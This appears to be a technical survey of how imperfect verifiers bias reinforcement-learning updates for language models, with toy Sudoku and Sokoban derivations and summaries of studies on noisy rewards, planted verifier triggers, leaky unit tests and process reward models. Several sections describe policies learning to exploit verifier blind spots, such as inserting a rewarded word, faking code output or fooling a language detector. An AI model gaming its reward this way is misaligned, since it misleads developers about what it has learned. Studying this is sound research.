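| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | none |

The sign of $J$ matters as predicted, and the share of the gain that remains with noise is close to $J$. This is roughly what we would expect if noise slows learning and the runs stop while accuracy is still rising. Runs that stop this early can't show that noisy training eventually catches up, and the paper leaves this open.

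The collapse at $J=-0.1$ is much larger than the model's formula predicts. According to the formula, the downward push should start about a third as strong as the upward push at $J=0.3$ with false positives. Yet the upward push led to a gain of 1.8 points, and the downward push to a loss of 12.6. One explanation in the paper is that a deteriorating language model writes longer answers, which get a score of 0 when they hit the length limit, so the true $J$ falls further during training.

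At $J=0.3$, false positives hurt training more than false negatives. The paper connects this to how fast errors vanish late in training, as $1/t^2$ without false negatives and as $1/t$ with them. But those rates would favour the verifier that makes only false positives. Conditions at the start of training are a more likely explanation. When only 13% of the programs for a problem are right, a verifier that rejects 70% of right programs accepts very few programs, so $\sigma$ is small and the advantages are large. A verifier that accepts 70% of wrong programs has a $\sigma$ more than twice as large. In the model's limit of very large groups, the gap $J/\sigma$ is therefore 2.3 times as wide with false negatives. With groups of eight it is only about 1.25 times as wide, because many groups contain no accepted program and provide no learning signal. The extra harm from false positives may thus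 be specific to hard problems.

### How much noise can training tolerate?

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) report the most striking tolerance of random errors. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO, an older algorithm that gets its baseline from a second learned model instead of a group of answers. For a randomly chosen share of questions, they flipped the rewards of all four sampled answers. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark started at about 5%. It peaked at 75.85% with correct rewards and at 72.02% with rewards flipped on 40% of questions. At 50%, where $J$ is zero, training collapsed.

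So a verifier with a $J$ of only 0.2 preserved about 95% of the gain, partly because performance had levelled off within 150 steps and a slower run could catch up. The gain also hardly required a correctness signal. When Lv and colleagues rewarded only phrases such as "first, I need to" and ignored the answer, accuracy still peaked at 70.21% before it declined. They take this as evidence that wrong answers often contain reasoning worth rewarding. The result also makes the benchmark a weak test of tolerance for verifier errors, because a verifier that never checked an answer could produce most of the improvement.

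The result doesn't hold for every model either. In *Checking the Checkers*, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of questions flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared flips of whole groups with flips of individual answers. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems, sampling 16 programs per problem and rewarding each program for the share of three unit tests it passed. They redrew the flips each time a problem came up, so no problem was permanently mislabelled.

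Flipping whole groups did little damage at low flip rates. Late in training, the average score on 90 validation problems was within 1 point of the 0.890 reached without flips at rates up to 20%, and 2 points below it at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40%, the peak score fell by 8 points. At 50%, it fell by 30 but stayed above the untrained model's score, probably because the experiment never flipped a separate penalty for failing to produce a code block.

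Flipping individual programs or test results lowered the best score more than flipping whole groups did. At a rate of 10%, the score fell from 0.900 to 0.891 with whole-group flips, 0.864 with program flips, and 0.854 with test-result flips. The results for individual flips come from only two runs each. A second model, GLM4 9B, also did worse with either kind of individual flip than with whole-group flips, but each kind was run only once.

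Each program's expected score is the same in all these cases, so the difference must come from how the errors fall within a group. Plesner and colleagues show that flipping a whole group exactly reverses its advantages, and that the average over many flips is $1-2p$ times the correct advantages, where $p$ is the flip rate. Individual flips change the ranking inside the group. If all 16 programs are right, flipping the whole group leaves their scores equal, so the update is still zero. With individual flips at 10%, 81% of such groups contain at least one false rejection, and a single rejected program gets an advantage of about −3.8 despite being right. The resulting updates cancel on average but add a lot of noise, and groups in which every program is right become more common as the model improves.

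Lv and colleagues expected the opposite, that flips of individual answers would only slow convergence. That may be true of PPO, which doesn't need to compare answers within a group.

### Large losses on a fixed budget

El Mansouri and colleagues found much less tolerance for random errors. They flipped the scores of individual answers while training small models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Each run lasted ten epochs, with five answers per question, a small KL penalty and no clipping. The table gives final accuracy.

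| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | $J$ | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 74.3% | 65.7% |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 71.1% | 60.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.4% | 59.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.9% | 53.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.2% | 50.2% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.4% | 35.0% |

Larger models didn't do consistently better. On the harder MATH benchmark at $J=0.3$, Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2 points, whereas Qwen3-4B fell from 52.2% to 24.9%. All these experiments used one random seed, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

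The paper emphasises its proof that, under a KL penalty, noisy training settles at a lower accuracy. The proof is correct but can't explain losses of this size. For Dr. GRPO, the ideal policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{J/\beta}$. The experiments used $\beta=0.01$, so even at $J=0.1$ the odds would grow by a factor of about 22,000, and a question that the model first answers correctly 10% of the time would end at 99.96%. The training runs evidently stopped far from that ideal. The fixed budget and the noisier updates are more likely causes of the losses, and the lack of clipping probably contributed. In a 50-step test with Llama-3.2-1B, adding PPO's standard clipping raised the accuracy of the noisy runs by 5.7 to 6.8 points, but the test had no noise-free run for comparison, so clipping might have helped just as much without noise.

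These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions, let training level off, and used a model that needed little information about correctness. El Mansouri and colleagues flipped individual answers and stopped after a fixed number of epochs. All of the results except the collapse of Llama-3.1-8B are compatible with $J$ setting the average direction. But the studies also differ in model, algorithm and task, so we can't say how much each difference contributes. Only Plesner and colleagues isolated one difference, the grouping of the errors.

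### From whole answers to single steps

All four of these training studies score whole answers, but the derivation of $\hat g=Jg^*$ also applies to single steps if the distribution of states is fixed and the error rates are the same in every state. If the rates vary between states, each state's contribution shrinks by its own $J$, and the total gradient can change direction because some contributions shrink more than others.

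The tolerable flip rates for outcome scores don't carry over to step verifiers. A flipped outcome score reverses the push on all 40 moves of a Sudoku game. If a step verifier flips each move's score independently with probability 0.2, about 32 of the 40 moves still get the right score, so the errors partly average out within a game. That should make random step errors easier to tolerate. But Yuan and colleagues normalize the scores at each turn across 128 games, and independent errors within that group resemble the individual flips that did more harm in Plesner and colleagues' work.

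It is harder to assume that a step-level verifier's errors are random. The flips in these experiments were random, but a fixed rule gives the same step the same score every time. The rule that checks only the row, column and box, for example, will accept C whenever the agent plays it in that cell, and more training data won't average this error away. Scores from fresh continuations do vary between attempts, but their error rates depend on how hard the rest of the task is.

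## Why are errors that the policy can learn to trigger worse?

Most real verifiers make systematic errors, which depend on some feature of the step besides its correctness, such as its format, its wording or which rule it breaks. If the policy can learn to produce that feature, training can make the errors more common.

### The bias as a covariance

Let $e(s,a)=\hat V(s,a)-V^*(s,a)$ be the verifier's error, which is 1 for a false positive, −1 for a false negative and 0 where the two verifiers agree. The bias is the average of $e$ times the score function. Within each state the score function averages to zero, so this average is a covariance:

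$$\hat g-g^*=\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\big(e(s,a),\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

For a softmax with one logit per action, the gradient bias for the logit of action $k$ is $p_k(e_k-\bar e)$, where $\bar e$ is the average error in that state. For the rule that accepts C in the Sudoku cell, $\bar e$ is 0.2, and this gives the same bias as before, (−0.10, −0.06, 0.16).

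A language model's parameters affect what it does in many grids at once, so it has no independent logit for each digit in each grid. Suppose the model adds $w f(s,a)$ to the logit of each action, where $f$ is 1 for digits that it has checked only against the row, column and box, and 0 for others. The score function for $w$ is then $f$ minus its average in state $s$, so the bias in $w$ is the covariance of $e$ and $f$, averaged over grids.

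If every grid looks like the Sudoku cell and only C has the feature, each grid contributes 0.16, and the bias in $w$ is 0.16. A verifier that accepts C in half of the grids and B in the other half has a higher disagreement rate, 0.25 instead of 0.2. But each grid where it accepts B contributes −0.06, so the bias in $w$ is only 0.05. Errors change the direction of the update when they favour the same learnable feature across states, and they partly cancel when they favour different ones.

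The covariance is also the gradient of the average error, because $e$ itself doesn't depend on $\theta$. If a verifier makes only false positives, its average error equals its disagreement rate, so the bias points in the direction in which disagreement rises fastest. The average error is minus that rate if the verifier makes only false negatives, which reverses the bias so that it points where disagreement falls fastest.

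When a policy is trained against a learned verifier, the update follows the gradients of both the exact reward and the error term. Where training ends up depends on which of the two the policy can raise more easily from its starting point. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this training as an adversarial attack that converges on the outputs the verifier overrates most, which accounts for the error term but not the exact reward.

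### Training can raise the disagreement rate

The disagreement rate counts errors on steps sampled from the current policy, so it changes whenever the policy does. In the Sudoku cell, one unit step moves C from 0.200 to 0.167 with the exact verifier and to 0.205 with the rule. With the rule, the disagreement rate rises even though the agent also becomes more accurate.

The later outcome depends on which accepted digit starts with a higher probability. The table shows the plain policy gradient with a step size of 1, first from the usual probabilities and then with those of A and C swapped. The values after 30 steps are approximate.

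| Start | Verifier | After 1 step | After 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.5, C 0.2 | Exact | A 0.594, C 0.167 | A 0.97, C 0.01 |
| A 0.5, C 0.2 | Accepts A and C | A 0.561, C 0.205 | A 0.86, C 0.12 |
| A 0.2, C 0.5 | Exact | A 0.242, C 0.467 | A 0.97, C 0.02 |
| A 0.2, C 0.5 | Accepts A and C | A 0.205, C 0.561 | A 0.12, C 0.86 |

When C starts out more likely than A, the first update with the rule still makes the right digit slightly more likely, but later updates make it less likely. Over 30 steps, the share of the agent's moves that the verifier accepts rises from 70% to 98%, while the share that are right falls from 20% to 12% and the disagreement rate rises from 0.50 to 0.86. Youden's index was 0.375 at the start, and if the errors had been random, any positive value would have been enough for A to win.

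The policy gradient raises the logit of each accepted action in proportion to its probability, so the more common action's logit grows faster. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this kind of process "rich-get-richer dynamics". The agent in the earlier example keeps playing C about 30% of the time only if the update raises both logits equally, as in the natural policy gradient, a variant that corrects for how the parameters affect the probabilities. With the plain gradient, C's probability slowly falls toward zero if A is more probable.

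A similar covariance describes how any feature of a model's outputs spreads. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that an update changes the average level of a trait by

$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s),$$

where $s$ is the amount of the trait in an output and $\omega$ is the factor by which the update multiplies that output's probability. (Biologists know this as the Price equation.) If the trait is "the verifier wrongly accepts this output", $\Delta T$ is the change in the rate of false positives. The equation also implies that training can't amplify a trait that no output shows.

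In one experiment, a trait spread even though the reward was exact. A small Qwen model was trained on multiple-choice arithmetic with a suggested answer in the prompt, and only correct answers were rewarded. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, five of nine runs ended with a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion. When they were right 25% of the time or less, the model didn't learn to follow them. The covariance matched the final change to within 0.016, but it only accounts for changes that have already happened. Forecasting them would require knowing how the policy will change.

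A verifier can also make more mistakes without any particular trigger. *Checking the Checkers* cites a test in which a verifier with no reference answers went from catching 68% of wrong answers to catching 17% as the models writing them got stronger.

### Planted errors in an arithmetic verifier

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They planted errors in an exact verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so they could train on the faulty scores while tracking the true ones. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, which both started at about 20% accuracy. Each run had 500 steps, with four answers to each of 64 questions per step and no repeated questions.

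Some of the planted errors were random. The systematic ones included rejecting correct answers written in a common mathematical format, accepting wrong answers that were close enough to the correct one, and accepting any answer that contained a certain word. The table gives first-attempt accuracy on 500 new questions after training.

| Verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
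| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers containing a polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers naming a programming language | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the outcomes into delay, plateau and collapse. In a delay, accuracy rises more slowly than in the clean run but reaches a similar level. In a plateau, it rises and then stalls well below the clean run. In a collapse, it eventually falls. Random errors and the format rule caused delay, although OLMo's accuracy was still some way below the clean run's when half of its right answers were rejected. The tolerance and the polite word caused plateaus, and the programming language caused collapse.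 The patterns held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

With the tolerance, the verifier's errors grew during training, and by about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave. All four answers to a question then get the same score, so the model has nothing left to learn from. For Qwen, the verifier was wrong about roughly 31% of answers at the end. A verifier that randomly accepts half the wrong answers starts out wrong about roughly 40% of answers but ends at 9%, because the model makes fewer mistakes.

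The models put the polite word at the start of their answers and then mostly reasoned correctly. Given 16 attempts per question, Qwen got at least one right answer 90% of the time, compared with 91% after clean training, so it could still solve nearly everything and had mainly failed to become more reliable. With the programming language, the models wrote something that looked like code and then made up its output, so the reward reinforced a whole way of answering that didn't work.

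False negatives did much less harm, even in extreme cases. One verifier rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly all right answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, while OLMo learned to mislead the language detector. This fits the covariance form, in which false negatives push the policy away from whatever triggers them. But the policy needs other answers that the verifier will accept, so it gets no learning signal from a domain where the verifier rejects everything.

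### Which triggers do the damage?

To explain why one word caused a plateau and another a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger. They compute each output's advantage with the exact verifier, then average it over the outputs that contain the trigger:

$$C(t)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\text{exact advantage of }y\;\big|\;y\text{ contains }t\,\big].$$

It is positive if outputs with the trigger tend to be better than average, and negative if they tend to be worse. They then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a particular three-token phrase. All of the phrases appeared in between 5% and 15% of the untrained model's answers. Four of the runs show the pattern:

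| Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |

Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse when they were common, but faded and did almost no harm when they were rarer. Phrases that appeared alongside good answers spread even when they were rarer, because the model learned them together with correct behaviour. In these cases, accuracy plateaued.

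The rare, unhelpful phrases fade even though the faulty verifier gives full marks to every answer that contains them. Egashira and colleagues' explanation, that the oracle reward doesn't reinforce these phrases, is therefore incomplete. The Sudoku cell suggests that the outcome also depends on the policy's starting point. C gets full marks there too, but it dies out when A starts ahead and takes over when C does.

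*Checking the Checkers* describes the damage as following the product of initial frequency and conditional advantage. This product is a natural candidate because it is the covariance between the trigger and the exact advantage, but it doesn't put the four runs in order. The run with a product of −0.017 collapsed and the one with −0.008 was almost clean, while the runs with 0.011 and 0.033 both plateaued. Initial frequency and conditional advantage both matter, but probably not as a simple product.

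The trigger also has to work reliably. When the verifier accepted the programming-language trigger only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, training went almost as well as with a clean verifier. When the trigger sometimes fails, its expected score falls below that of a correct answer instead of matching it.

The same verifier can also be harmless for one policy and ruin another. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never produced the programming-language word during training, and its learning curve looked like the clean one. But it collapsed with most of the tolerances, while the base models only stalled. Knowing the verifier's error rate, or even its exact blind spot, is therefore not enough to predict how training will go.

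### A stricter tolerance can do more harm

Egashira and colleagues also tested a one-sided tolerance, with the verifier accepting near misses only above the right answer or only below it. This verifier accepts fewer wrong answers than the symmetric one, so its false-positive rate starts lower, but it led to worse results, especially for OLMo.

The covariance form explains this if we take "the answer is too high" as the feature. If a model errs equally often in both directions, a symmetric tolerance accepts high and low near misses alike, and their contributions to the bias along this feature cancel. A one-sided tolerance halves the number of verifier errors, but the contributions of those that remain don't cancel. Egashira and colleagues likewise suggest that the one-sided signal pushes the model towards over- or underestimating. A step-level verifier could easily have such a flaw, for example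 if it accepts tool calls that request too much data but rejects those that request too little.

### Leaky unit tests

Systematic false positives don't always spread. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied naturally occurring errors in the tests for MBPP, a set of short Python problems. Each problem comes with about three tests, which accept many programs that fail a larger set of about 105 tests. They accept the same wrong program every time, so their errors are as systematic as the planted ones.

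Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 of these problems with GRPO, rewarding some runs with the original tests and others with the extra tests. Each set of tests had five runs with different seeds, and each run lasted 400 steps. Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. On other problems, scored with the extra tests, the two groups of models ended only 0.20 points apart, and the 95% upper bound on the harm from training with the original tests was 0.75 points.

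False positives made up about 15% of the rewarded programs throughout, with no upward trend. New runs of 800 steps with two other small models showed no growth either, although for one of them the experiment could easily have missed a modest rise. The exact share is uncertain because the extra tests have faults too. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded false positives from the main experiment and found that 48% were actually wrong. Many of the others had failed only because of defects in the extra tests.

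The errors could have spread, because in about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so false positives received all of the positive advantage. But the untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs, and on the problem with the largest leak, all 55 genuinely wrong programs were different. Zhang concludes that the tests selected mistakes the model already made, and that the model did not learn to exploit the tests.

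I think the main difference from the arithmetic experiments is whether the same habit is rewarded on every question. A polite opening word earns a reward on every question, so every question pushes the same parameters in the same direction. A Python test that wrongly accepts a particular mistake rewards it only on that problem, and faulty tests for other problems reward different mistakes. The covariances of these errors with any shared feature should be small or of mixed sign. Neither experiment tested this directly, and the models, tasks and error rates also differ.

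A policy can learn to trigger an error whether or not someone planted it. *Checking the Checkers* describes training against a language-model judge with a blind spot that nobody had planted, after which 94% of the policy's outputs were the same short phrase. Zhang's result covers only small models and short programs. A stronger model might find a flaw that many leaky tests share, such as never checking empty inputs.

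### Process reward models that accept plausible mistakes

Learned step verifiers tend strongly towards false positives. *PRMBench* (2025), a test set for process reward models, found two models that correctly judged more than 95% of correct steps but only about 17% of wrong ones. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) found that a leading model from the Qwen team accepted 69.3% of the wrong steps in PRMBench.

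One proposed cause of these errors is the training data. In PRM800K, a widely used set of labelled maths solutions, 73.1% of the steps are correct, although only 14.2% of the solutions are. A wrong solution usually contains many correct steps before its first mistake. A model that learns to label each step separately can therefore do well by accepting whatever looks plausible.

Agrawal and colleagues' method, PRISM, instead trains the model on pairs of steps that continue the same partial solution, and the model learns to score the right one higher. This suits reinforcement learning, where only differences in score between steps from the same partial solution affect the expected update. To get harder examples, they also use later steps from the same solution as wrong answers, since a step can be true and still come too early. PRISM lowered the share of wrong steps accepted to 47.1%, but it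 also lowered the share of right steps accepted from 95.4% to 87.3%.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that false positives are inherently worse than false negatives, but they prove it only for best-of-N selection, where a verifier picks one of many sampled answers. If a share $p$ of the answers is right and the verifier accepts every right answer and a share $\alpha$ of wrong ones, the chosen answer is right with probability at most

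$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\alpha},$$

however many samples there are. With $p=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.693$, that is 38%. False negatives alone impose no such ceiling.

This ceiling doesn't carry over directly to training, because training repeats the selection from an improved starting point. Each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by $1/\alpha$, so the odds keep growing if $\alpha$ stays at 0.693. But if the policy learns to make mistakes that the verifier accepts, $\alpha$ rises towards 1 and progress stops, as happened with the arithmetic tolerance.

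When Agrawal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, it scored 42.5% on GSM8K with PRISM and 31.2% with the original process reward model. With PRISM, it also scored higher on two other benchmarks, slightly lower on two, and the same on one. PRISM may mostly have reduced the damage done by training. *Checking the Checkers* cites a related experiment in which training against a process reward model cut GSM8K accuracy from 71.11% to 31.16%, matching the PRISM baseline. If the setups match, the model trained with PRISM still ended far below its starting accuracy.

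It isn't clear how much of such damage comes from errors that the policy learned to trigger, because none of these accuracy figures shows whether false positives became more common during training. *Checking the Checkers* does report one result that suggests some of it does. After a policy had trained against a process reward model, rephrasing its responses removed 43% of its gain in reward. Much of what the policy had learned was apparently wording that the verifier scored highly, and the same wording can earn a reward on many problems.

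## What changes when the task has many steps?

The limits so far compare a verifier with an oracle verifier, one step at a time. But we train an agent to finish a task, and the oracle's approval of each step is only a stand-in for that. If $g^{\text{succ}}$ is the gradient of the success rate, the total error of an update has two parts:

$$\hat g-g^{\text{succ}}=(\hat g-g^*)+(g^*-g^{\text{succ}}).$$

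The disagreement rate limits only the first bracketed term, which a perfect verifier would remove without changing the second. In long tasks, an early action can also change which states come later, and therefore how often the verifier errs.

### A perfect step verifier can lower the success rate

In Sokoban, a warehouse keeper pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them. In the third version of their paper, Yuan and colleagues use seven-by-seven rooms with three boxes. Their oracle runs a breadth-first search, which checks every position one move away, then two moves away, and so on, until it finds $D(s)$, the smallest number of moves that solves the puzzle from state $s$. A move earns 1 if it reduces this distance by one, so if several routes tie for shortest, the first move of each earns 1. Any other legal move earns 0, and an illegal move earns −1.

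The first move of a slightly longer route earns 0, even if the route solves the puzzle. A push that jams a box into a corner and makes the puzzle unsolvable also earns 0.

Suppose the agent has three options and plenty of moves left, and that it will solve the puzzle unless it jams the box. With one logit per move, the two rewards change the logits as follows, per unit of step size:

| Move | Probability | Change under the step oracle | Change under the success reward |
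|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Detour | 0.7 | −0.07 | 0.14 |
| Box into corner | 0.2 | −0.02 | −0.16 |

Training with the step oracle lowers the probability of the detour more than that of the fatal push, because the agent takes the detour more often. Most of the agent's successes came from the detour, so the success rate at first falls by 0.0048 per unit of step size. The disagreement rate is zero throughout.

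With more training, the agent settles on the shortest route and solves the puzzle, so here the second gap slows training but doesn't change the final result. That depends on the oracle's preferred moves always leading to success, which they don't in Minesweeper. When Yuan and colleagues let the oracle play, it won only 78.6% of games, partly because some boards force a guess.

Their newer Sudoku reward has a milder version of the Sokoban problem. A correct digit earns 1 only in a cell that the oracle would fill next, which is a cell with one possible digit or, if there is none, a cell with the fewest candidates. A correct digit elsewhere earns 0, although the order of the digits makes no difference to the solution. But a wrong digit earns −1, so the reward at least distinguishes a correct digit placed out of order from a wrong one.

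### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Adding rewards for progress can also change which behaviour is best. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on reward shaping, describes a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles because it received a reward for moving towards its goal but no penalty for moving away.

The Sokoban reward would have the same flaw if the agent tried to maximize total reward. An agent that solves a 12-move puzzle by the shortest route earns 12 points. An agent that alternates between stepping towards the solution and stepping back earns 18 points in 36 moves, the limit that Yuan and colleagues set in evaluation, possibly without ever pushing a box.

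Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, show how to add rewards without this side effect. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and reward each move from $s$ to $s'$ by

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount applied to later rewards. With $\gamma=1$, the potentials of all intermediate states cancel, and a run of $T$ moves earns an extra $\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$ in total. If the potential is zero wherever a run ends, this extra amount depends only on the starting state, so every policy gets the same bonus and the best policy stays the best.

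For Sokoban, a natural potential is $-D(s)$, where $D(s)$ is the distance to the solution, set to some large finite value for positions that have no solution. A step towards the solution then adds 1 to the reward and the step back subtracts 1, so moving back and forth gains nothing.

Ng and colleagues also prove that any added reward that is not a potential difference can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, and we can't rule this out without knowing more about the environment. The rewards of Yuan and colleagues are not potential differences, and they replace the outcome reward instead of adding to it, so their paper makes "no general claim of policy invariance".

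Immediate credit keeps the agent from pacing back and forth. The update for each move uses only that move's own score, so the point for stepping forward again doesn't reinforce stepping back. But the agent also learns no foresight from later rewards, so all of its foresight has to come from the oracle's search.

### Advantages as step rewards

A different step reward is the change in the chance of success. Take some reference policy $\mu$. Let $Q^\mu(s,a)$ be the chance that $\mu$ finishes the task after action $a$ in state $s$, and let $U^\mu(s)$ be its chance from $s$ before anyone has chosen an action. The advantage is the difference:

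$$A^\mu(s,a)=Q^\mu(s,a)-U^\mu(s).$$

On average, this advantage equals the outcome reward plus a potential difference, with $U^\mu$ as the potential. The intermediate values cancel as before, so the average total advantage over a run is the success rate of the policy being trained minus that of $\mu$. Since the success rate of $\mu$ is fixed, maximizing the total advantage also maximizes success. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) use this in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* to prove that the advantage of any policy, however weak, is a valid step reward.

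The same isn't true of $Q^\mu$, which many process reward models estimate. Jia and colleagues construct a task in which the policy that maximizes total $Q^\mu$ falls short of the best one by at least a third of the reward range. A simple case shows why. An agent chooses between a safe route, which succeeds 60% of the time whatever it does next, and a hard route, where one of the two next actions always succeeds and the other always fails. The reference policy takes the safe route, but would pick the failing action on the hard one.

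| | Safe route | Hard route with the right second action |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Total $Q^\mu$ | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0 + 1 = 1.0 |
| Total advantage | 0 + 0 = 0 | −0.6 + 1 = 0.4 |

Summing $Q^\mu$ over the steps counts the safe route's chance of success twice, which wrongly ranks that route first. Summing the advantages ranks the routes correctly, and the two totals differ by exactly the difference between the routes' chances of success.

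However, this result requires that later rewards also credit earlier actions. With immediate credit, where each action is credited only with the reward for its own step, the hard route's first step scores −0.6 and the safe route's scores 0, so the agent learns to avoid the hard route. Using the advantage instead of $Q^\mu$ doesn't change the expected update in this case, because the two differ by the same amount for every action in a given state. Immediate credit works if the reference policy plays well enough that the value it assigns to a first move already reflects good moves afterwards.

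Jia and colleagues also allow for errors in the learned reward. If its root-mean-square error is $\delta$ on some set of steps, the trained policy's success rate is below the best possible by at most

$$2T\sqrt{C}\,\delta+\varepsilon_{\text{alg}}.$$

$T$ is the number of steps, and $\varepsilon_{\text{alg}}$ is how far training stopped short of maximizing the learned reward. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest factor by which any policy could visit a step more often than that set contains it. With 50 steps, perfect coverage ($C=1$) and an error of one percentage point, the first term alone is 1, which is the most that two success rates can differ, so the guarantee rules nothing out.

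In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) add the advantages of a reference policy, which they call a prover, to the outcome reward. They point out that adding the trained policy's own advantages is pointless, because a standard policy gradient already weights actions by how much they change that policy's chance of success. The extra term would only make the update larger, without changing its direction.

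For other provers, they derive a lower bound on the improvement from one small update:

$$\text{improvement}\;\ge\;c\,\eta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_s\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^\mu(s,a)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A^\mu(s,a)\,A^\pi(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $c$ is a positive constant. The first term is large if the prover's chance of solving the problem differs a lot between the agent's possible actions. The second is negative if the prover and the agent tend to rank those actions in opposite orders. A strong prover can make the first term small, because it solves the problem whether the last step was useless or good. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded steps with a strong prover's $Q^\mu$, the trained models only rephrased the question.

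"Rewarding Progress" suggests a prover that runs the agent $K$ times from each step and keeps the best attempt. If the agent's chances of success after two different steps are 10% and 30%, a prover with four attempts has chances of 34% and 76%, so the gap roughly doubles. With 32 attempts the chances are 97% and nearly 100%, and the gap almost disappears. A prover is useful when its chances differ clearly between steps, so even one weaker than the agent can help.

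The theorem assumes exact advantages, a separate set of logits for each state, and the natural policy gradient. It addresses the second gap, between a step reward and success, and does not account for the verifier's own errors.

### Does the bias grow with the number of steps?

Yuan and colleagues' original claim that errors are not amplified holds for an average over steps, but it needs two qualifications when we add up the steps of a run.

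Let $\epsilon_k$ be the disagreement rate at step $k$. With immediate credit, step $k$ adds at most $G\epsilon_k$ to the bias, where $G$ is the maximum length of the score function. Over $T$ steps the bound is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{T}G\,\epsilon_k=T\,G\,\bar\epsilon .$$

This grows with $T$, but the exact gradient is also a sum over $T$ steps. If each step contributes about as much to the gradient on a long task as on a short one, the condition for guaranteed improvement is no harder to meet.

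Many algorithms credit an action with later rewards too, including the step-reward version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*. An error at step $k$ then multiplies the score functions of all $k$ actions up to that point, whose sum can be as long as $kG$. If the disagreement rate is the same at every step, the bound becomes

$$\sum_{k=1}^{T}k\,G\,\epsilon=\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\,G\,\epsilon .$$

For a task of 50 steps, the bound is $50\,G\epsilon$ with immediate credit and $1{,}275\,G\epsilon$ with later rewards included. When later rewards are included, the bound also depends on when the errors happen. Suppose the verifier is wrong about one step in each 50-step run, a disagreement rate of 2%. The bias is at most $G$ if the error always falls on the first step, $25.5\,G$ if the errors are spread evenly across steps, and $50\,G$ if the error always falls on the last step, because every earlier action is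 also credited with the mistaken reward. With immediate credit, the bound is $G$ in all three cases.

The quadratic bound is a worst case, reached only in special circumstances. The product of a later error and an earlier score function averages to zero unless the earlier action changes how likely the later error is. If errors are random with the same rates in every state, and all runs have the same length, the expected update is still the exact gradient multiplied by Youden's index, even when actions are credited with later rewards. The bias is then the same fraction of the exact gradient regardless of task length, and the update's direction stays correct. The direction can be wrong when the agent can steer itself into states where the verifier is too generous.

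The claim that verifier errors are not amplified depends on crediting each step only with its immediate reward. Crediting steps this way also loses the general guarantees about shaping and advantages. A developer who wants the agent to learn from the rewards to plan ahead has to credit steps with later rewards too, and accept that verifier errors can then have a larger effect in the worst case.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* describes a similar effect in text generation, where the model is not being trained. When a learned verifier guides the model as it writes an answer, the verifier's seemingly harmless errors can build up and make standard methods fail badly.

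### Early mistakes change later states

The one-step bound holds the distribution of states fixed, but the verifier may be less reliable in states the agent reaches through its own mistakes.

A rule that checks a Sudoku digit only against its row, column and box can accept a wrong 7. In the correct solution, the 7s for that row, column and box belong in two or three other cells. The rule will now reject a 7 in any of those cells because it conflicts with the wrong one. One false positive has therefore produced two or three false negatives, in states that an agent without that mistake would never reach.

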